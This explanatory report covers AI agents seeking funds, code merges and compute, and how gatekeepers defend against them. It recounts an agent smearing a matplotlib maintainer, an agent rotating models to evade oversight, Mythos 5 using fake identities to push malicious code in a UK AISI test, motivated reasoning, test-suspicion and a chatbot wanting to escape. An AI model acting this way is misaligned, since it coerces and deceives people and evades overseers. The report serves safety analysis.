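The rule didn't stop people from giving. The campaign had five donors when an agent first wrote about the rule, in *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders* (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026), and another 12 people gave $305 after that. Nobody can say how much the agents would have raised without the rule, or how many strangers they would have annoyed. A reader of Bruce Schneier's security blog described an experiment by the mathematician Hannah Fry in which an agent with no such rule had to sell a novelty mug or be shut down. It emailed about 200 people and organisations.

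### Truth Terminal and the $50,000 grant

In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on X. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, had made the chatbot by training Llama, Meta's freely available model, on his conversations with Claude. Its posts included crude jokes, musings about internet culture, and statements that it wanted to escape onto its own hardware.

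International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* follows the negotiation, which took place in public. Truth Terminal posted that it was talking to Andreessen about being bought and released, but that it would rather have a guarantee that people would respect its intentions. Andreessen suggested a grant instead of an investment and asked what it needed. It asked for:

- "a CPU to call my own"
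- $10,000 to $15,000 for further training
- $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security"

Ettinger reports in *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become* that the AI also asked for a little money for Ayrey. The two items with prices total $30,000 to $45,000, so Andreessen gave the AI roughly everything it had asked for.

Ayrey controlled what the public saw. In the CIP interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he said he chose among the model's possible continuations and steered towards the novel ones. He also filtered its posts for bigotry and dangerous ideas before they went out. He maintained that the tweets were the model's own, and told The Defiant, in *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*, that he didn't put messages into its prompts. Even if the model wrote every tweet, readers will think it funnier and more persuasive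 than it is if a person picks the best of ten drafts. A writer for Blockworks guessed that Ayrey had also nudged the bot towards Andreessen.

Ayrey also controlled the money, acting as an unusually open proxy for Truth Terminal. The bot had claimed to own a bitcoin wallet before it had one, and Ayrey then set one up. He told The Defiant that he controlled the wallet and planned to transfer it to a legal entity. According to Pirate Wires, he set up a foundation in January 2025 through which the bot could enter into contracts with the help of human custodians.

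### Persuaded by a machine or amused by an artist?

Andreessen's firm encouraged the more exciting version of the story by calling the bot "an autonomous chatbot" in its podcast summary for *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024). Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) argued that Andreessen knew he was giving the money to Ayrey, and that both men played up the story for fun. The Information similarly described the gift as an apparent attempt to fund Ayrey's project.

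Andreessen's account supports the sceptics on who received the money. In the podcast, translated in ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT* (2024), he said that he had in effect sent the money to Ayrey, although he had negotiated with the bot. He had also looked at many chat logs from Ayrey, which convinced him that the bot really did talk like that. His firm was already making small grants to people doing this kind of experiment, so the bot didn't have to talk him into an unfamiliar kind of spending. He had considered investing but decided against it.

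Most likely, the bot's posts still won Andreessen's attention, and Ayrey's involvement made it reasonable to send money. Andreessen found the posts hilarious, and he might never have heard of Ayrey without them. Ayrey also said that the model had "persuaded me" to act on its behalf. A bot with the same jokes but no identifiable owner would have been a much stranger recipient, and Andreessen would have had nobody to ask for the logs.

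Truth Terminal later received much larger sums, but conversation had less to do with them. In October 2024 somebody unconnected with Ayrey created a cryptocurrency named after one of the bot's jokes. Truth Terminal promoted it, and the price soared. Holders sent the bot free coins, and within days its wallet was worth just under $500,000 on paper, though selling that many coins at once might have pushed the price down. People then created thousands of other coins and sent the bot some of those, hoping that a mention would raise their value. This was more like paying for advertising than giving money to a persuasive speaker, because Truth Terminal could offer the attention of its followers, who numbered about a quarter of a million by early 2025.

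The bot's money and audience also made it a target. Pirate Wires reports that it once promoted a coin because another account had threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually added a filter to reduce the bot's dealings with cryptocurrency traders.

### Twenty-four hours to reach $10

The third case involved much less money and much stricter rules. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2 September 2026), Schneier published two emails he had received. The first sender signed as Tenner and claimed to be an autonomous instance of Claude. Somebody had given it a rented server, a limited budget for running the model, and a cryptocurrency wallet holding $4.75. It had 24 hours to increase the balance to $10. It was not allowed to use its operator's identity, forge documents, bypass identity checks, or claim to be human if sincerely asked.

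By the time the agent wrote to Schneier, it had been trying for about twenty hours. It offered him a free account of what had stopped it and didn't ask him for money, adding that it "would rather it were used than funded". Schneier was a sensible choice because he has written about computer security for decades. He published the email, which gave the agent a large audience. Neither the email nor his post gives the wallet's final balance, and there is no sign that he or his readers sent any money.

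The email's main finding was that identity checks had never blocked the agent, because other obstacles always came first. Some sites required a captcha, while others rejected connections from data centres or deleted posts from new accounts. Payment services such as Stripe and PayPal would have taken about two days to pay out, so even a sale in the first minute would have come too late. A marketplace for AI agents let it in without an identity check, but the only job that would have paid in time required it to put up $13.27, nearly three times what it had.

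The agent stated in the first line of every post that it was an AI. Sites treated it exactly like a program that hid the fact and, according to the email, this rewards concealment. That argument has some merit, but disclosure doesn't seem to have hurt this agent much, because its data-centre address and day-old account would have counted against it anyway. The second email Schneier published, also apparently from an agent, described another obstacle. Of 257 sites in one social network that asked newcomers to fill in an application, eight had hidden or planted an instruction to catch AI systems that filled in the form.

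One reader suspected that a person was pretending to be an autonomous agent. Schneier replied "Possibly", and said that both emails read like AI writing. Style can show that a model wrote the words, but not that it decided to write or chose the recipient. The email is therefore better evidence about the obstacles, which anyone with a server could check, than about what agents do when left alone.

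### From a good conversation to a payment

What a fundraiser collects depends on how many people listen, what share of them give, and how much each one gives. Conversation experiments mostly measure the second and third. Suppose an agent persuades twice as large a share of its listeners as a human fundraiser does, but only a tenth as many people will listen to it. If the gifts are the same size, it will raise a fifth as much. At Claude's rate in the charity experiment, an extra 21.3 pence per conversation, it would take about 4,700 conversations to raise an extra £1,000, and although an agent could easily hold that many, it would first need 4,700 people who wanted to talk. (They could, of course, have given more if they had had more than £1 to spend.)

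Donors also need less trust in an agent when it is raising money for charity. The AI Village's donors paid the charity directly through established donation sites, so they didn't have to trust the agents with the money. But someone asked to fund an agent's own computing power would want to know who controls the account, what the agent will do with the money, and whom to sue if its story is false. Truth Terminal's donor could ask Ayrey these questions. Tenner wasn't allowed to use its operator's name, which kept it honest but left it with no reputation to offer.

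A company can give an agent an audience and a bank account. *Lyzr used its own AI agent to help raise a $100mn round* (Dina, 2026) reports that the software company Lyzr used its own agent to deal with more than 130 investors while raising $100 million at a valuation of about $500 million. This is Lyzr's own claim, and the company benefits from making it because it sells AI agents. The investors were also buying shares in a business, and might have invested anyway if an employee had answered their questions. Still, the agent had an audience and a bank account from the start, so the small sums that agents have raised alone are a poor guide to what they could raise for an established firm or charity. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no well-documented case of an agent obtaining investment, credit or compute for itself just by asking.

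The law may soon make it easier for agents to receive money. Fortune (2026) describes a proposal in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, for an "artificial intelligence company" run day to day by an AI agent. At the agent's direction, the company could own property, take on debts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Its single member, a person or another entity, would have to make sure it had enough capital. Delaware plans to test the idea under supervision first. Such a company could give an agent access to ordinary loans and contracts, which a cryptocurrency wallet does not. But a lender would still look at the member's finances before the agent's arguments, and an agent with $4.75 would have to persuade somebody to become that member.

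## AI agents asking software maintainers to accept their code

An agent that can't raise $10 can still ask a software maintainer to accept its code, which costs the maintainer no money. An open-source maintainer reads a proposed change, runs the project's tests, perhaps asks for corrections, and then either merges the change into the program or closes the request. Merged code goes out with the next release and runs on the computers of everybody who installs it, usually with all the program's permissions. A bank that installs the release runs the agent's code without ever having dealt with the agent. Accepted code is therefore a form of access, and the gatekeeper who grants it is someone most of the program's users don't know.

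Many software maintainers are unpaid. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* describes a "tidal wave" of AI-generated code reaching the volunteers who run matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. People copy some of it from chatbots, and agents submit some of it themselves.

### The matplotlib refusal

In February 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster. Willison (2026) notes that it was responding to a task the maintainers had labelled "Good first issue". Projects use that label for easy jobs that help new contributors learn how things are done.

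Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, saw from the account's website that it was an AI agent. It ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people give a model a personality and leave it to work on their computer and across the internet. Matplotlib required a human who understood the code to take responsibility for each contribution. Shambaugh closed the request and explained that the task was meant for people.

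Soon afterwards the agent published a blog post, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". Its main complaint, which Mossdorf quotes in *WTF*, was that its change made the code 36 per cent faster, while one of Shambaugh's had made it only 25 per cent faster. Nobody had rejected the agent's change for being too slow. The agent also looked through Shambaugh's past contributions and, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*, used them to portray him as a hypocrite who feared competition and wanted to "protect his little fiefdom".

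A day later, after a public argument under the original request, the agent posted an apology and promised to read projects' rules more carefully. Matplotlib's maintainers did not accept the change, and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

Shambaugh called the post an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper", and thought a similar attack would work today on the right person. He later estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen online sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link to its post instead of his. The attack was closer to coercion than persuasion, because it gave maintainers a reason to fear rejecting code but no new reason to think the code was good. It failed with Shambaugh, but a maintainer with less support from colleagues, or with something to hide, might have given in.

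Shambaugh also worried that other AI systems would find the accusations and repeat them, for instance when an employer used one to screen job applicants. Something similar happened within days, without the agent's help, when the news site Ars Technica covered the story and quoted sentences he had never written. He complained about this in a follow-up post, which the AI Incident Database copied. Ars Technica withdrew the article, and 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* attributes the invented quotations to AI.

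### Who was behind MJ Rathbun?

Some readers doubted that the agent had acted alone. 404 Media pointed to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where people had been behind much of the seemingly striking AI behaviour.

The operator then contacted Shambaugh anonymously. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of his account, the operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it was doing. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, but left the agent running for six days afterwards and didn't explain why.

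Nobody can verify this anonymous account, but it is plausible. The agent's personality file told it to hold strong opinions and not to back down, which might have been enough to produce the post without an order. While the agent was active, Shambaugh could not find out whom to complain to. Unlike most companies that submit bad code, this operator had no name or reputation at stake.

### The July 2026 test

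Five months later, another agent was refused, but this one had hidden that it was an AI and its code was malicious. It was taking part in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that measures what new models can do. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test, in which seven models had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. The institute ran the challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the real internet, aimed at people and organisations outside the test. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth.

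In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project unrelated to the test, and used false identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer spotted the problem and refused. A member of the public had also become suspicious and opened code from the agent in an isolated environment. That person warned the maintainers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). The agent was still pressing the maintainers when it used up the computing budget for its run.

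The institute had made this easier in several ways. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. It hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the intended solution impossible, although agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. The public can't use these models set up this way, and the institute saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

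It also cautioned that it had observed only a few events under very specific conditions and couldn't say how likely they were elsewhere. In August it was still unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. It found no evidence of real-world harm. These caveats matter a lot for estimating how often agents will do this, but less for judging how the maintainer performed, because nobody had told the maintainer about the test and the request looked like any other from a stranger.

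### The October analyses

On 23 October 2026 the institute and Anthropic each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", as Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports. (Alignment here means that a model reliably acts as its developers and users intend.)

Both organisations replayed the run with simulated websites, so that nobody else could be affected. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of Anthropic's replays that started early in the run. When Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people, the figure fell to 13 per cent. But once an attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped of its own accord in only 2 per cent of replays, or 5 per cent if the record made clear that the developers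 were real. Anthropic hypothesises that the model gains a kind of "momentum", because its notes on what it has already done imply that somebody has approved its course.

The institute's team started from a later point, when Mythos 5 was about to submit the code. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 continued in every replay they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 replays. Yet when they asked it directly, and had given it enough of the information about the maintainer, it generally acknowledged that the attack would harm a real person.

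Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was part of the simulation. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was another AI agent from a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant. Järviniemi and colleagues found that its clearly invalid reasons always favoured carrying on, which they call evidence of "motivated reasoning". They can't say what in the training produced it.

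They also tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. This is how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the test:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
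| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5 here, beginning the attack in between 0 and 13 per cent of Anthropic's own replays. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the reason. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped. The institute points out that the newer models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might not behave well with a real maintainer.

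The improvement also depends on the test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports a separate Anthropic assessment in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated runs, down from about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. In the institute's replays of the July incident, Mythos 5.1 and every other model except Opus 5.5 sometimes continued the attack. This is compatible with Anthropic's low figures, which come from replays that began before the model had committed itself to anything.

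OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, attacked more often than its predecessors, and UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it, too, created fake identities. However, it stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its behaviour in those runs may not predict what it would do to real people.

By the time a maintainer receives a request, the agent has already decided to send it. If momentum is the right explanation, telling the agent that it is bothering a real person will probably not make it stop. Practical barriers may be more effective. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gave up on an attack in the 100 scenarios, they mostly cited such barriers, while the other models mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. This is a reason to keep the barriers, though a more capable agent would presumably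 get past more of them.

### A published rule and a careful reviewer

Shambaugh could reject MJ Rathbun's code without judging its quality, because the rule concerned who was responsible for the code, which he could learn from the agent's own website. A better argument or faster code wouldn't have changed the decision. He could refuse in a minute, point to a policy that applied to everybody, and leave the agent to find a human sponsor.

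The same rule would have done little against Mythos 5, which presented itself as a person. The maintainer had to notice the problem in the code while apparently independent people were saying it was fine. UK AISI wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" because it depended on human vigilance, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. A reviewer who catches 99 out of 100 bad changes still lets one through, and an agent can keep submitting changes to one project or try a hundred projects.

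A rule against agents therefore mainly catches those that are honest about being agents. The agent that wrote to Bruce Schneier complained that websites reward concealment. That complaint is stronger here, because MJ Rathbun disclosed that it was an agent and had its code refused for that reason, whereas an agent that passes for human gets a review. The requirement that the human understand the code is harder to evade for somebody who has pasted in a chatbot's answer, since a maintainer can ask why a line is there. But an agent posing as a person could answer immediately, and perhaps better than many honest beginners.

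The request was public, so a stranger could read it, test the agent's code and warn the maintainer. Other gatekeepers often lack this advantage. Applications for chip export licences, for example, are confidential, so outsiders can't check them and warn the officials who review them.

In both cases, the code would stay out of the project unless a maintainer accepted it, so the agents couldn't get it in just by outlasting the maintainers.

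### Should support from other users count?

Support from other users can help a maintainer judge whether people want a feature. It is very little help in judging whether the code is safe, because most users haven't read it and the accounts may all belong to whoever sent it. American agencies also receive fake comments, but there the number of supporters is at least meant to reflect public opinion, whereas malicious code is harmful however many people support it.

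People used apparent public support to pressure a maintainer before AI agents could. In 2022, several accounts complained that the volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, was working too slowly and should share control. He gave a helpful contributor known as Jia Tan the power to approve changes. Two years later, that contributor hid a back door in the tool. Andres Freund, a software engineer, found it while investigating why logging in to a computer took half a second longer than usual. Many security researchers think the complaining accounts were part of the plot, though nobody has publicly identified the people behind them. That campaign took more than two years of work, and an agent could run many such campaigns at once.

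Maintainers would be wrong to ignore strangers altogether, because the warning in July 2026 also came from a stranger. They can give strangers' warnings more weight than their endorsements, because a false warning wastes some time and perhaps delays a good change, whereas a false endorsement can help put malicious code on thousands of computers. Warnings are also usually easier to check, because the person giving one tends to say what is wrong. Someone could still send false alarms about a rival's work, so maintainers should test a claim before acting on it.

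An endorsement can be useful if it contains something the maintainer can verify, such as the results of a test that anybody can repeat. It then doesn't matter whether the sender is a person, an agent or the contributor under another name. An endorsement that only expresses confidence is useful only if it comes from a person the maintainer already knows, who has read the code and wouldn't make the same mistakes. A long record on the site is weaker evidence, since Jia Tan had one, and an agent could build one by sending small, useful fixes to many projects.

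### New rules and who bears the cost

Some projects had already restricted AI-written contributions. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned them in 2024. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws because too many AI-written reports described flaws that didn't exist.

In February, GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib and millions of other projects, began letting maintainers turn off outside proposals or accept them only from approved collaborators. That month the developer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a tool that lets a project accept contributions only from people vouched for by someone it trusts. Vouch would have stopped a false identity created a day earlier, and probably a group of such identities endorsing one another. It would have been less effective against Jia Tan, who had earned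 the trust of the project's maintainer.

After the July incident, UK AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the people they had contacted. It promised tighter limits on internet access and monitoring that can block an agent during a test. According to Bot Mutiny, the institute has since committed to running such tests without internet access until it has stronger controls. This protects maintainers from the institute's experiments, but projects still have to deal with agents that people run at home, as MJ Rathbun's operator did.

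Stricter rules make it harder for honest people to contribute. A scientist who wants to fix a single bug may know nobody who can vouch for them. People who write poor English often use AI to explain their changes, and a reviewer might take the polished text as a sign of an agent. Projects may also turn away good code, as matplotlib may have done if the agent's figure of 36 per cent was right.

If a project has no rule against code from AI agents, its reviewers lose time to that code. Suppose a volunteer has five hours a week and each review takes half an hour, so they can do ten reviews. If 40 proposals arrive and 30 of them come from agents, a volunteer who picks at random will spend about three-quarters of the time on agents' code and review two or three of the ten proposals from people. If a rule lets the volunteer refuse each agent's proposal in a minute, they can turn away all 30 in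 half an hour and review nine of the ten from people. This saving disappears if the agents pretend to be human, because the volunteer then has to investigate the sender as well as read the code.

Experienced maintainers could often fix a "good first issue" faster than they could explain it to a beginner. They explain it anyway because some beginners stay, and a few eventually take over part of the reviewing. Maintainers mostly don't get this benefit from reviewing an agent's easy fix. If agents take the beginners' tasks, a project may get its small fixes sooner but have fewer people to check the large ones a few years later. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* describes a similar risk for the actuarial profession, where volunteers write the magazine and run the qualifying exams.

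## Audits, caps, identity checks and second approvals: what has been measured

If a gatekeeper wrongly approves one in every 1,000 bad requests, somebody who sends 5,000 of them has a 99.3 per cent chance of getting at least one approved. Few people would write 5,000 requests, but an AI agent could do it cheaply.

### The arithmetic of repeated requests

If p is the chance that the gatekeeper wrongly approves a bad request, and n is the number of bad requests, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A second reviewer lowers p, and a cap on applications lowers n. This is what each does to the example:

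| Defence | Requests | Chance of at least one wrong approval |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 5,000 | 99.3% |
| Second reviewer, fully independent | 5,000 | 0.5% |
| Second reviewer who follows the first once in 100 times | 5,000 | 5.3% |
| Second reviewer who follows the first nine times in ten | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| One reviewer and a cap | 6 | 0.6% |

If two reviewers each wrongly approve one bad request in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, one bad request in a million gets past both. If the second reviewer instead copies the first reviewer's decision nine times in ten, about 900 in a million get past both, so the second review stops only about a tenth of the first reviewer's mistakes. Copying just one decision in 100 makes a wrong approval about ten times as likely as it would be if the reviewers were independent. Two officials who read the same AI model's summary of an application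 could easily share mistakes more often than that.

The formula holds only if every bad request has the same chance of success and a mistake on one doesn't make a mistake on another more likely. The second condition is doubtful. Suppose one gatekeeper in 1,000 approves everything and the others never make a mistake. An agent that sends 5,000 requests to one gatekeeper, picked at random, has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the same as if it had sent one. If it sends one request to each of 5,000 gatekeepers, its chance is again about 99.3 per cent. That figure therefore fits an agent that tries thousands of funders or software projects better than one that pesters a single official. The first condition is doubtful too, because gatekeepers get tired, which raises p, or notice a flood of similar requests, which lowers it.

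A cap works only if the gatekeeper can tell applicants apart. With a limit of six requests per applicant, an agent would need 834 names to send 5,000. The names would cost about $417 at 50 cents each, roughly what the broadband industry's campaign paid for each fake comment in 2017, and over $83,000 at $100 each. An identity check can therefore help by raising the price of a name, even if a determined applicant can get past it.

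Extra checks also turn away good requests. If each of two independent reviewers wrongly refuses 5 per cent of good requests, requiring both to approve raises the share wrongly refused to almost 10 per cent. Putting the burden of proof on applicants, as drug regulators do, should lower p. An all-or-nothing vote on a list, as with military base closures, leaves lobbyists only one decision to influence at that stage. Nobody seems to have tested either approach in an experiment.

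### Audits in Indonesia and Brazil

Audits happen too late to prevent the first mistaken approval, but they may deter people from abusing what they receive. The best experiments concern officials who steal public money, which differs from deceiving a gatekeeper to get it.

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a road with public money. A typical grant was about $8,800. Villages normally had a 4 per cent chance of a government audit. After the grants were awarded but before work began, a randomly chosen group of villages learned that auditors would definitely come and would read out their findings at a public meeting.

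To measure theft, engineers dug holes in the finished roads and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel they contained. Surveyors checked local prices and wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village said it had spent. He also built four short test roads to find out how much material is lost without theft, for instance by blowing off a truck.

In villages without a promised audit, 27.7 per cent of the reported spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2 per cent in villages promised one. The estimated reduction ranged from about 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the statistical method, and Olken settled on about 8. Villages that had already had a first audit during construction did no better than those still waiting for one, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than anything the auditors corrected.

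Almost a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain. One reason is that although the auditors found some fault in 90 per cent of villages, most faults were procedural, such as a missing receipt, and wouldn't prove theft in court. Officials also gave more of the road jobs to their relatives, which the auditors didn't check. An AI agent would presumably keep immaculate receipts, so an auditor would need to examine what the money had bought, as Olken's engineers did.

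Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring. His team sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and in some villages added anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, but overall losses hardly changed. The forms helped only where schools handed them out. Neighbourhood heads who handed them out seem to have favoured villagers who already supported the project. Public monitoring works poorly if the people being monitored can choose who responds.

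An audit cost about $500 per village, including villagers' time and the wider economic cost of the taxes that paid for it. Olken estimated a net benefit of $245, even though he counted the officials' lost takings as a cost. Audits have the advantage of not excluding anyone in advance, but an honest village that lost its receipts would still have had to explain why they were missing.

Brazil has run audits on a much larger scale. Since 2003 its government has chosen municipalities by public lottery and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for a week or two. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) compared municipalities being audited for the first time with those that had been audited before. Because the municipalities were chosen by lottery, the difference should reflect the effect of the earlier audit. Municipalities with an earlier audit had 8 per cent less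 corruption and were 20 per cent more likely to face legal action afterwards.

Avis and colleagues measured corruption by counting irregularities, such as school meals that the government had paid for but nobody delivered. They found no effect on ordinary mismanagement. The 8 per cent probably understates the programme's effect, because both groups faced the same risk of another audit, and comparing them leaves out any effect of that risk. They also summarise another Brazilian experiment, in which the auditors told 120 municipalities that 30 of them would be audited a year later. The share of purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20 per cent.

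News of an audit also affected neighbouring towns. In towns with local media, corruption fell by 7.5 per cent for each additional neighbour that had an audit. After police arrested one mayor in 2010, an activist's blog reported that the mayor of a nearby town had left in a small plane, afraid of being arrested next.

According to Avis and colleagues' model, fear of legal consequences explains 72 per cent of the reduction. This limits how far the result applies to AI agents, which can't go to prison. A company that runs an agent under its own name can be sued and has a reputation to lose, so audits should influence how it sets the agent up. Audits would deter an anonymous operator, like the one behind MJ Rathbun, much less. They also work better for grants of money than for code or compute, since a funder can sometimes recover a grant, but nobody can take back computing that an agent has already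 used.

### Six grant applications a year

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) capped grant applications after seeing evidence that AI tools had enabled some lead investigators to submit more than 40 in a single round (NIH, 2025). Starting with the 25 September 2025 deadline, the policy limits each investigator to six applications a year, including resubmissions. Proposals for training grants and conferences don't count towards the limit. If NIH discovers after making an award that AI wrote much of the proposal, it can suspend or end the grant.

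The cap was unlikely to reduce the total much. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) noted that only 1.3 per cent of applicants had submitted more than six applications in 2024. If each had sent nine, the cap would have removed 39 applications per 1,000 applicants.

The total number of applications has in fact grown. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record 33,640 applications for the round that ended in May 2026. The January 2027 round already had more than 35,000 before the small-business deadlines. Most review panels now discuss 30 to 35 per cent of applications instead of about half. Applications in the middle third can still be funded without discussion. NIH introduced this arrangement to clear a backlog from the 2025 government shutdown, then kept it because so many applications were arriving.

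AI is only one possible reason for the increase. The Association of American Medical Colleges reports in *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) that NIH made fewer awards in 2025 and fewer still in 2026, so more scientists had reason to reapply. But other funders have seen similar growth. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) describes an analysis by Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon of 12 funders around the world, whose applications rose by an average of 57 per cent between 2022 and 2025. Rees and Wilsdon say it isn't yet possible to tell how much of this is due to AI.

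The cap presumably stops one person from sending 40 proposals, as intended, but it can't do much about thousands of scientists who each send one or two more. For an AI agent seeking grants, the bigger obstacle may be that each application needs a named investigator, usually at a university with its own checks. *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*, from the University of California, San Francisco, requires a certification from investigators for each application before it goes to NIH.

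A limit of six applications a year also constrains some productive scientists. An investigator who has three ideas and must resubmit each one once reaches the limit. At UC Davis, about two dozen investigators exceeded six applications in the 2025 financial year, and the university advised its staff to think carefully about what role they take on colleagues' proposals. A cap can therefore discourage collaboration as well as mass-produced applications.

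Rees and Wilsdon call bans on AI-written proposals "impossible to enforce" and want funders to look more at applicants' past work. As on Freelancer.com, looking at past work would count against honest beginners as well as new agents. They also report that the share of applications below the quality threshold fell from 20 per cent in 2018 to 5 per cent in 2025, so reviewers increasingly have to choose among proposals that all look good.

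Some funders, including the British Academy, draw lots among proposals that pass a quality threshold. Polishing a proposal beyond that threshold doesn't improve its chances, but each additional proposal gives the applicant another chance to win, so a lottery needs a cap on proposals per applicant even more than ordinary review does. NIH has also considered limiting how much project grant support a researcher can have at once (*What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap*, 2026). Such a limit would reduce how much one applicant could accumulate, but it wouldn't make a wrong approval less likely.

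### The Arup video call

In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a request for money that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer. Fortune (2024) reports that he put his initial doubts aside and, after a video call with people who appeared to be the officer and other colleagues, sent about $25.6 million in 15 transfers. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person. According to Business Insider, he discovered the fraud about a week later, when he contacted headquarters.

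The employee may well have thought that several people had confirmed the request. But the same fraudsters had faked all of those people, so their agreement was no better evidence than the original message. They were like the second reviewer in the worked example, who always follows the first. The World Economic Forum (2025), introducing an interview with Arup's chief information officer, points out that the fraudsters did not need to break into the firm's computer systems.

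China Daily (2024) reports that the call was a recording and that the employee had no real interaction with the people on screen. Asking them a question might have exposed the fraud. Questions are a weaker test now that software can imitate a face and voice live.

Contacting headquarters exposed the Arup fraud because the fraudsters didn't control who answered, but by then the money had gone. Hong Kong's police recommend checking requests for money through more than one channel, or agreeing on a code word in advance, according to IFEC (2025), an investor education body. This is sensible advice, but no public trial seems to have measured how much fraud it prevents. The Arup case can't show how often employees would check, or how often the check would fail.

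The check takes only about 33 hours a year if a firm makes 200 large payments and each call takes ten minutes. The rule should apply to every large payment, so that a junior employee doesn't have to decide whether to doubt the boss. It will delay some urgent payments, and it can hold up payment to a small supplier who has just changed banks and isn't answering the phone. The check also requires a phone number that the firm already had, which a funder doesn't have for a new charity.

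A call checks who is asking, but not whether the request is a good idea. If an AI agent had persuaded the real chief financial officer to make the payment, he would have confirmed it when called. Preventing that requires a second person to judge the reasons for the payment, preferably before hearing what the first person decided.

### Identity checks on buyers of compute

An agent with money could try to rent compute from a cloud company. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. The proposal would have required them to collect details such as names, addresses and means of payment, make sure that foreign resellers did the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

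The proposal rested on President Trump's January 2021 order on identity checks and President Biden's 2023 order, which added the reporting of AI training. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but left his own in place. As of early December 2026, the department doesn't seem to have issued a final rule. Its November 2026 rule on chip exports gives data centres a reason to find out which customers are Chinese-owned, but it doesn't require general identity checks.

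Since 2022 India has required cloud companies to record customers' verified names and contact details, along with their reasons for buying the service, and to keep these records for at least five years. China requires people to register under their real names for many online services, including cloud accounts. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the developers of large models but doesn't make cloud companies identify everyone who rents a server.

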